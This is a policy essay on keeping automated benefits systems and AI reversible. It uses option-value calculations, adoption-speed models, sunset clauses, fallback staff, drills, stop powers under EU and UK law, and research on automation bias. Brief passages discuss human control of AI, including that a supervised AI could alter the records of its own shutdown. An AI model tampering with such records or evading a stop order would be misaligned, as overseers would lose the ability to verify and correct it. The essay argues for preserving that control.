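Suppose a benefits agency is considering an automated system. The system has a 60 per cent chance of working well, which would be worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm, which would be worth −120. The agency can adopt it now or wait until it knows which will happen.

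| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait for the truth, at a cost of 15 | 0.6 × 100 − 15 | 45 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw at a cost of *c* if the system is harmful | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × *c* | 60 − 0.4*c* |

If the agency cannot withdraw, adopting now has an expected value of 12, which is 33 less than waiting. Waiting costs 15 but avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing 120, an expected loss of 48. If the agency can withdraw at a cost of *c*, adopting now is better than waiting as long as *c* is below 37.5. At a *c* of 20, adopting now is worth 52. At a *c* of 120, withdrawing costs as much as living with the harm, so adopting now is again worth only 12.

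The agency also needs to be much surer of a system it can't remove. If it had to choose now or never, it should adopt at any chance of success above 55 per cent, but if it can wait, it should adopt irreversibly only when that chance is above 87.5 per cent.

These results assume that the agency knows the probabilities and the size of the gains and losses, and that it cares only about the average result. They also assume that the whole truth emerges with time, whether or not anybody uses the system, that the agency can still adopt it then, and that withdrawal removes all the harm except *c*.

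The assumption about learning matters most. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if people learn nothing in the meantime. But waiting would still beat irreversible adoption if its chance of exposing a harmful system was above 31 per cent. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution before irreversible choices holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not always.

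Few researchers have measured option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, by contrast, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three-quarters of what respondents would pay to improve the water. Neither study gives a figure for automated government, but the Costa Rican result suggests that an agency should check its estimates of 100 and −120 before refining the timing of its decision.

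### When only use reveals the truth

Some effects of a technology appear only after many people have used it for years. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the resulting problem the dilemma of control. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not have predicted the air pollution.

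A technology gets harder to control partly because people lose the skills to do without it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct later controls.

The dilemma changes the agency's calculation. If only use can reveal whether the system is harmful, the agency loses 15 by waiting and learns nothing. If it then adopts irreversibly, the result is worth 12 − 15 = −3, so it would have done better to adopt at once.

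A small trial may be better than either. Suppose the agency tries the system in a tenth of its offices for a year, at a cost of 20, which includes the cost of delay everywhere else. If the system is harmful, those offices lose 12, a tenth of the full harm, before the agency ends the trial. If the trial always reveals the truth, it is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 − 20 = 35.2

That is much better than adopting everywhere with no way to withdraw. If *c* is more than 62, it is also better than adopting everywhere with a way to withdraw, though *c* now has to include any harm done before withdrawal.

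However, a small trial may miss the harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the chance of discovering harm is proportional to use. On that assumption, a trial in a tenth of the offices has only a one in ten chance of exposing a harmful system, and the agency's trial is worth −8. The trial would need about a 52 per cent chance of exposing a harmful system to be worth more than adopting at once.

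A trial can detect some kinds of harm better than others. A trial of a few hundred cases would have exposed Robodebt's faulty income averaging if someone had checked the results against payslips. But if a fault affects one claim in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 claims has only a 39 per cent chance of including an affected claim. A one-year trial would also reveal little about lost skills, because caseworkers in the agency's other offices would still be deciding claims.

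Gans uses his assumption to work out how fast to adopt a technology when people may learn more about its harm. He compares learning from use with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting the technology. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best rate of early adoption, compared with having no chance to learn.

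| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

To see how large these effects can be, suppose the agency's system would be worth either 100 or −120 in each of two years. If the agency can learn which only by using the system, and can withdraw after the first year, it should adopt everywhere as long as it thinks the probability of harm is below 62.5 per cent. It would risk losing 120 in the first year to find out whether the system would bring a gain of 200 over both years.

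If the agency can't withdraw and the chance of harm is 40 per cent, Gans's equations imply that it should begin with about five-eighths of its offices. That is far more than a small trial, because in this model a small trial reveals little. If the harm is easy to spot, the agency should start with fewer offices.

### How fast to adopt AI

Gans wrote partly in response to a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He argues that slowing adoption may also slow the discovery of harm. This argument is weaker against the letter than against a ban on use, because people could have kept using GPT-4 and discovering its harms during the pause.

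Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that people learn about a technology's harms as time passes, regardless of how many use it. In their model, a disaster may reveal that a new technology is harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to stop using it. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

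Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it would take five years on average to arrive. After five years without one, the chance that it is still to come has fallen to about 20 per cent. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and extend it to others as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

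Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's abilities, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Being stuck with the technology after a disaster is worse when the technology is more capable. And when the benefits will keep growing for a long time, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

Whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman give better advice depends on the kind of harm. Researchers can test a benefits system's arithmetic on old claims before anyone uses it, but they can't use those claims to test whether people will stop appealing against its decisions. Gans himself notes that laboratory tests may miss the effects of changes in people's behaviour.

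*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator and a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator but does not bear all the harm it might cause. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up its technology in each period and adjusts later caps as information arrives. A similar rule for a benefits agency might let software decide up to 10 per cent of claims in the first year and, unless audits found problems, up to 30 per cent in the second.

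They prove that the right series of caps gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows. A firm with private evidence of danger can go slower than the cap, but one that is careless about other people's losses can't go faster. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, which matters because a rule does little good if everyone expects the government to drop it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof leaves open where a government should set the cap, who should decide, and how to enforce the decision. They also assume in their model that the regulator wants what is best for society. That may not hold when the government is both the regulator and the user, as it is with automated benefit decisions.

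They say the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. What people learned is relevant to whether the pause would have been wise, but the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence than it looks. In the agency's original example, irreversible adoption turns out well six times in ten, even though waiting is the better choice.

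Firms face a version of the same problem when they decide whether to install AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. Technology improves while a firm waits, but the firm does not get better at preparing data, training staff or checking results. A pilot builds some of that ability, but it is better than waiting only if the ability is worth more than the pilot costs.

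Tewari also finds that rapid progress can be a reason to delay full deployment. Suppose today's system is worth 100 a year, next year's will be worth 150, and a firm that installs today's system can use only a fifth of the improvement. Next year that firm will have a system worth 110, while a firm that waited can install one worth 150. An adaptable design that captured most of the improvement would remove much of the reason to wait.

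Tewari works for a venture capital firm and counts only the adopting firm's profits. A public agency would also have to consider claimants, and should use a pilot to look for harm as well as to train its staff.

### Precaution and the cost of refusing

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) applies option value to regulation. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size or likelihood should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. He also proposes a separate principle of special precautions against catastrophes, partly because people tend to underestimate them and politicians tend to put off paying to prevent them.

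In his 2008 paper, Sunstein distinguishes two reasons for caring about irreversibility. One is the loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The other is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. People may limit what they will spend to save a species without thinking that the same sum would make up for its extinction. Likewise, refunds could not make up for the suicides that Robodebt caused.

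Sunstein also warns that permanent harm justifies precaution only if it is serious, since even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent.

Sunstein's main objection to strong forms of precaution is that refusing to act can also cause harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects any rule that requires regulating an activity even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He calls such a rule "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, his 2008 paper notes that cutting fossil fuel use may lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own.

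Some losses from refusing automation would be just as final as the losses automation might cause. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about 76 more patients per thousand while using AI than before they had it. If even a few of those polyps would have become fatal cancers, a hospital that spent a year considering the software would have allowed deaths that adopting it later could not undo. Similarly, if an agency takes three months to decide a benefit claim that reliable software could decide in a day, it can pay the arrears later, but it cannot make up for a winter that a child spent without heating.

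The agency can include such losses in the cost of waiting. If that cost rises from 15 to more than 48, irreversible adoption becomes better than waiting. But people lose from the delay only if the system would have worked, which has a 60 per cent probability, so the loss in that case would have to exceed 80 for the expected cost to exceed 48.

The decision also depends on how long each loss continues. Suppose a good system would save ten lives a year, while a harmful one that nobody could remove would kill five people a year for thirty years. With the same probabilities as before, waiting for one year loses six lives on average, and avoiding the harmful system saves sixty. Waiting is clearly better if a year is enough to learn whether the system is good or harmful. If learning this takes more than ten years, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

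The objection therefore defeats precaution as a blanket rule, but there is still a good case for short delays that are likely to produce an answer. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also argues that delay can miss an opportunity. For instance, an agency whose most experienced caseworkers are about to retire may have only a year to compare the software's decisions with theirs. If it waits longer, it may still be free to adopt or reject the software but no longer have the best way to decide.

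### What the calculation leaves out

The simple example treats the exit cost, *c*, as fixed. In reality it tends to rise with use, as people lose skills and other systems come to depend on the new one. Suppose that a study costing 15 would reveal before adoption whether the system is faulty, but that a fault would take time to appear in use. If *c* starts at 10 and rises by 10 a year, adopting without the study is better only if the fault appears within two years and nine months. An agency that relies on being able to withdraw should therefore estimate the exit cost at the time a fault is likely to appear, which may be much higher than on the first day.

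The example also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If the agency gets all of the gain but bears only a quarter of the harm, it values irreversible adoption at 60 − 0.4 × 30 = 48, more than the 45 it would get by waiting. It therefore adopts, although society as a whole would do better if it waited. The Post Office was in a similar position while subpostmasters paid for Horizon's errors. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms may adopt too fast for the same reason.

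Precaution can be unfair too. Sunstein notes that the burden of preserving a society's options may fall on the people least able to bear it. When a government keeps its options open by delaying a system that would pay benefits faster, poor families wait longer for their money.

A harder problem is that nobody can list every possible outcome in advance. Collingridge thought people should make decisions they can correct instead of relying on better predictions. The example partly supports him. Suppose half the possible harm is of a kind no study would look for, but all of it would show up in use. Waiting for a study is then worth 21 instead of 45, and adopting with a way out is better as long as *c* is below 97.5. An agency that can withdraw is protected against any fault that someone eventually notices, including those a study would miss because its designers hadn't thought of them.

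That protection depends on people still wanting to withdraw. The calculation assumes that the officials who discover the harm will judge it as today's officials would. But they may have invested their careers in the system or never have known anything else. People become reluctant to abandon a project even before it is finished. Sunstein cites an American case in which Judge Stephen Breyer argued that a court may need to halt a project until officials have studied its environmental effects, because they are less likely to change course once they have started building.

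Suppose withdrawal is free, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that the people in charge will want it if the system proves harmful. Adopting now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 120 = 36, which is less than waiting. Even with free withdrawal, adopting now is better only if the chance that they will act is above about 69 per cent. An agency can therefore overestimate its safety if it relies on a withdrawal that its successors will not carry out.

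A government sometimes wants to bind itself or its successors, and flexibility is then a disadvantage. Sunstein calls the benefit of such limits "precommitment value" and notes that a commitment can also create new problems.

The 69 per cent figure also depends on today's officials being right about what counts as harm. If their successors keep the system out of informed preference and not just habit, keeping it is no loss. An agency deciding today cannot know which motive its successors will have, but it can ask whether they will have the evidence to tell informed preference from habit.

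## Rules and designs that keep withdrawal possible

An agency that automates its decisions today can make it easier for its successors to reverse the change, though it can't make them want to. Several tools can help meet the five conditions for reversal, but each does little for some of them, so a government that relies on just one may still be unable to withdraw.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a system's legal authority on a fixed day unless legislators vote to renew it. This makes expiry the default, as Jefferson wanted, and gives legislators a reason to review the system. It also takes up legislators' time, and suppliers will probably charge more for a contract that might end early.

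Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws that would close agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, found that about a third of these states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its law and employs permanent staff to conduct the reviews. Since 1977 it has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 more elsewhere, but it has renewed most of the agencies it reviewed.

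Legislators can also routinely renew expiring laws or ignore the expiry date. Britain's parliament passed temporary anti-terrorism powers in 1974 and kept renewing or re-enacting them until it passed permanent ones in 2000. The US Congress still funds programmes after their authorisation runs out, and the Congressional Budget Office put that funding at about $516 billion for 2024.

The surveillance powers that Congress granted after the attacks of September 2001 show that an expiry date can matter when legislators know how a power is being used. Sixteen provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two, including one that the government secretly used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. These early deadlines achieved little because most legislators did not know what they were renewing. Edward Snowden revealed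 the bulk collection in 2013, and when the provision next expired, in 2015, Congress restored it only with a ban on the practice. The provision lapsed again in 2020 after the two chambers failed to agree.

An expiry date can also make legislators more likely to adopt a system. *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) found that bills in the US Congress were more likely to pass if they had an expiry date. Legislators who doubt a system may accept it as temporary, but the country may depend on it by the renewal date.

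To keep withdrawal possible, an automated system's mandate should lapse if nobody votes to renew it, and the checks on the system should continue without a vote. The European Union's July 2026 regulation amending its AI Act gives the European Commission certain rule-making powers for five years, but these renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, so the five-year limit is closer to a reminder than to an expiry date. A US draft bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) would have ended independent audits of AI developers after three years unless Congress renewed them, while allowing the developers to carry on.

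### Fallback capacity and drills

Fallback capacity is the people, records, equipment and procedures that let work continue without the automated system. It preserves the ability to do the work and provides part of an affordable substitute for that system. Its main cost is paying people to do what software could do more cheaply.

Aviation has the longest experience of maintaining such skills. In the United States and Europe, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they take regular simulator tests. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual flying errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. But in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no adequate way to check whether airline pilots were keeping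 up their manual skills.

Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested 66 airline pilots and found, as Haslbeck and Hoermann later did, that those who had recently flown more by hand flew more accurately. This supports regular practice, but neither study assigned pilots to practise, so better pilots may have chosen to fly by hand more often. Hand-flying alone is also not enough, because pilots need to maintain situational awareness. Benefits office staff should likewise decide whole claims, because typing an answer into a form would preserve very little of their skill.

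A cyberattack gave Britain's Department for Work and Pensions an unplanned test of working without its online services. The department detected the attack on Thursday 26 November 2026 and took the services down at 9 p.m. as a precaution. Nobody could make a new claim for Universal Credit or the main disability benefit on the Friday, according to Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*. The Universal Credit platform returned the following Wednesday, as LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reported, but new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person.

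Regular payments continued at about 2.5 million a day, possibly because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) clears payments several days in advance, as the minister responsible explained in IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack*. The department also put more staff on its phone lines. According to its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department handled urgent cases by phone, let people backdate delayed claims where appropriate, and promised not to penalise anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. These rules protected most claimants from the worst effects of delay, though a young carer waiting for a missing payment had to borrow from friends. The department found no sign that the attack had caused delays like his.

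The attack was a limited test, because the department lost its websites for a few days but its staff did not have to take over calculating millions of payments. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records the department's statement on 3 December that it had not estimated the cost. A planned drill would have measured the cost and shown how long the staff could have kept going.

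Drills fail when managers stage them. If managers know the date, they can clear the backlog beforehand and borrow the best caseworkers from other offices.

### Several suppliers and portable data

An AI supplier is easier to replace when the government already has a second one, as the Pentagon found when it lost the only AI model on its classified networks. A second supplier also strengthens the government's bargaining position. But the government then has to manage two contracts and give up some of the savings of scale.

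A second supplier is much less useful if it depends on the same things as the first. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.25 per cent of the time. If they rent the same cloud servers, and those servers cause four of the five percentage points, both are unavailable at once more than 4 per cent of the time. Two companies that build on the same AI model have a similar problem.

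When data is portable, a customer can take its records to another supplier in a usable form. The switching rules in the EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, let cloud customers leave with no more than two months' notice, normally followed by a 30-day move. The act is due to ban switching fees from January 2027. But an agency that recovers all its claim files may still lack the prompts, tests and settings that made the old system work, as happened with Maven. Contracts should cover these too, and the agency should occasionally load everything into a rival's system to check that it works.

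Neither tool does much to help people take work back from machines. Two competing suppliers of benefits software would both lose business if people resumed the work, so they may lobby together against it.

### Preserved records

Records let people relearn work that nobody currently does. They also help a government judge whether to withdraw a system, because it can compare new decisions with old ones. An office would need to keep each version of its rules, its training manuals, and a sample of claims that people decided, with their reasons. A trainee could then decide an old claim and check the answer against the original decision.

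Storage is cheap, but the files contain details of people's health, income and families, which privacy law may require the office to delete. Removing names helps, but the details of an unusual case may still identify someone. Records can also become unreadable. In 1986 the BBC published a digital survey of British life to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book, a survey of England written on parchment. The parchment was still legible in 2002, but by then hardly any working machines could play the BBC's discs, and specialists had to rescue the contents.

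The supplier should not hold the only copy of a system's records, because it could then control access to them, as Fujitsu and the Post Office did with the records that subpostmasters needed. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, adds that the AI under supervision should be unable to alter the records. This matters because a system's own account of what it did cannot prove that someone stopped it.

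### Reversible nuclear waste disposal in France

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste about 500 metres underground at Cigéo, a site in the east of the country, in a project that will last more than a century. A 2006 law requires the disposal to be reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the site in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change course.

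The operator therefore has to design the site so that machines can remove the containers, and has to begin with a pilot phase. The 2016 law also requires a review of reversibility at least every five years, and only parliament can authorise final closure. The plan thus keeps the containers retrievable and provides regular occasions to decide whether to retrieve them. Keeping this option open costs more, because the tunnels and linings have to stay sound for longer. It also conflicts somewhat with safety, since an open site needs people to guard it against fire, flooding and theft, while a sealed one is supposed to be safe without them.

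Cigéo has not yet received any waste, so nobody knows whether its reversibility will last, but another French site, StocaMine, gives reason for doubt. In 1997 StocaMine, in a former potash mine in Alsace, received a permit to store toxic industrial waste on condition that the storage was reversible. It took in about 44,000 tonnes before a fire in 2002 ended deliveries. The rock slowly closed in on the tunnels while officials and residents argued about removing the waste. Workers took out some of the most hazardous material, but in 2023 the state authorised leaving the rest there indefinitely, partly because removal had become dangerous. The legal condition was not enough without a deadline for deciding whether to remove the waste and ongoing work to keep the removal route usable.

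### The power to stop a system: current law

A legal power to stop a system is useful only if the order takes effect in time. Eurasia Review's article sets a useful standard: people must be able to detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the order and confirm that it worked before the harm becomes unacceptable. Australian officials failed this test when they were slow to detect and pause unlawful payment cancellations.

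Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and halt it in a safe state. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply, because the July amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for benefits and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. High-risk systems already in use by these dates are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

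Article 14 has two other gaps. The act's definition of AI leaves out software that only applies rules written by people, so the act might not cover a European version of Australia's home care algorithm. A system can also have a working stop button even if nobody in the office knows how to decide a claim without it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a government can often avoid the rule by passing a law. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person merely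 pass on the score.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, describes the changes as refinements. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU legislators were still negotiating in July 2026. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, relaxed its version in 2025. In either form, the right protects a person against a decision but gives no one the power to withdraw the system.

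### Proposals and guidance

A British MP has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down an AI system or the data centre running it. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to endanger lives or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, according to a July 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. A faulty benefits system would probably not qualify, because software can make errors without having been compromised.

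The US SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt AI models almost as soon as it passed. It would also let a federal agency require AI developers to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

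Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations. According to an opinion piece in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no, the framework has people approve an agent's work at critical and irreversible steps instead of watching it continuously. Technical limits restrict what each agent can do, and other agents raise the alarm if it behaves unusually. This requires less human attention, but someone has to identify the irreversible steps in advance and might overlook one, such as suspending a tenant's benefit.

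On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 countries to sign this "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, one of its four principles would be that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The proposal is not yet binding, but it addresses outside pressure, which the other tools barely do. A government has less to fear from keeping the ability to withdraw if other governments keep it too. However, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and an agreement without the United States would leave much of the pressure in place.

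### Why a signature may not amount to control

Many of these rules rely on a person to approve or overrule what a machine recommends, but that person may have too little time to review each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine care.

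More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to trust automated advice even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid.

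Experience helps people resist wrong advice from a machine, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists advice that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the advice was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

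Human checks on machines may still help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but did better where people alone had outperformed the AI. A caseworker who often decides claims unaided may therefore be a useful check on the software, while one who has only ever approved its answers may do little more than slow decisions down.

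Requiring a signature can make matters worse. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. A person who signs without real control may also take the blame when the system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*).

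An agency can plant some wrong recommendations to test how well its caseworkers check recommendations before signing them, as airport security managers add fake weapons to X-ray images. If caseworkers catch only five of 20 planted errors, the agency should not count their approval as human control. It has to remove the planted errors before they affect anyone's payments.

### Cost, entrenchment and abuse

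The most obvious objection to these tools is that duplicate capacity is expensive, but an office can reduce the expense by keeping only some of its caseworkers. In the earlier example of an office with a million decisions a year, keeping all 170 would cost £8.5 million a year at £50,000 each. Keeping 40 would cost £2 million, or £2 per decision. At the training rate assumed earlier, the office could expand from 40 caseworkers to 200 in six months, and the original 40 would decide nearly a quarter of the claims in the meantime.

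Whether a fallback is worth its cost depends on what the agency would do without it. In the earlier example of a system that might prove harmful, an agency that will adopt the system anyway should pay up to 40 to cut the cost of withdrawal from 120 to 20. If the agency could wait instead, it should pay only up to 7, because waiting is already worth 33 more than adopting with no way back. When a fallback is expensive, the agency may do better to wait.

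Safeguards can also become entrenched. Fallback staff may defend their jobs after they are no longer needed, and an office may keep collecting signatures that no longer help catch problems. Regular reviews should remove safeguards that fail their own tests. Safeguards should not lapse automatically, because they tend to look least necessary when a system has been running smoothly for years.

The objection about abuse is more serious, because governments already misuse the power to switch things off. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many during protests, conflicts or elections. A government that could halt any AI system might use the power against a critical newspaper or an uncooperative company. Under Anthropic's draft US bill, the government could halt a model only by asking a federal judge (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI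 Safety Bill*, 2026). Anthropic would benefit from that limit, but involving a judge is sound. A court might be too slow in an emergency, so ministers could be allowed to stop a system for a few days if they publish their reasons, and need a judge's approval to extend the halt.

A justified order can still hurt people who depend on the system, as the shut-off of Anthropic's models in June did. According to the Mondaq article, contracts rarely help, because AI companies' terms usually let them suspend a service that has become unlawful to provide. Running the model in a local data centre doesn't help either if the supplier can still connect to it and shut it down. The article recommends using older models where they are good enough, and having another supplier or a manual procedure ready.

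If a benefits office simply shuts down its software, payments stop as well. A safer design would keep paying everyone the last confirmed amount and block new suspensions and debts. Suppose the office pays 500,000 people £400 a month, and a further 1 per cent of them stop qualifying each month. After three months, it would have overpaid about £12 million out of £600 million. That loss would be much easier to put right than half a million missed rent payments.

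### An automated benefits office

The same office could combine the tools as follows.

| Tool | Arrangement | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The software's mandate ends after five years unless parliament renews it | Parliament renews it without discussing the evidence |
| Fallback staff | 40 caseworkers decide nearly a quarter of claims without seeing the software's answer | Each budget cuts their number |
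| Second supplier | A rival's software decides a tenth of claims | Both suppliers depend on the same model or cloud |
| Records | The office keeps old rules and a sample of reasoned decisions on its own equipment | A trainee cannot work out why an old claim succeeded |
| Power to stop | A named official can halt new decisions while payments continue | Some automated decisions continue after the order |

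To test these arrangements, the office should run without the software in a tenth of the country for ten working days once a year. An outside auditor chooses the date and keeps it secret. The region may use only its share of the fallback staff, four people, because it could not borrow staff from its neighbours in a national withdrawal.

1. The official gives the order, and the auditor times how long it takes for the last automated decision to stop, using records that neither the software nor its supplier can change. The limit is the start of that night's processing, when the software would normally suspend payments.
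2. Existing payments continue. By the next morning, the staff must be able to open claims and start deciding the urgent ones, such as those from people with no income.
3. For ten days the auditor counts how many urgent claims wait longer than three working days, and how many people miss a payment.
4. Afterwards, reviewers check 200 of the staff's decisions and 200 of the software's without knowing which are which. If about 90 per cent are correct, a sample of 200 measures accuracy to within roughly four percentage points.

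If 80 of the region's 400 daily claims are urgent, four people working six hours a day can keep up at fifteen minutes a claim, because they can decide 96. At twenty minutes a claim they can decide only 72, and after ten days 80 urgent claims are waiting. The office would probably not discover that five-minute difference without a test.

The exercise should not harm claimants, so if an urgent claim has waited three days, the office can use the software's answer to pay it and record a failure. Ten days is also too short to test whether the office could recruit and train another 130 people, so every few years it should train a small group from scratch and time how long they take to reach the required standard.

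The office publishes the results, including the cost. If the office fails the test, the law could stop it from automating any more kinds of decision until it passes a second one. Shutting down the software would punish claimants for the office's lack of preparation. The last test should take place at least a year before the mandate expires, so that parliament has time to pay for more caseworkers before it votes.
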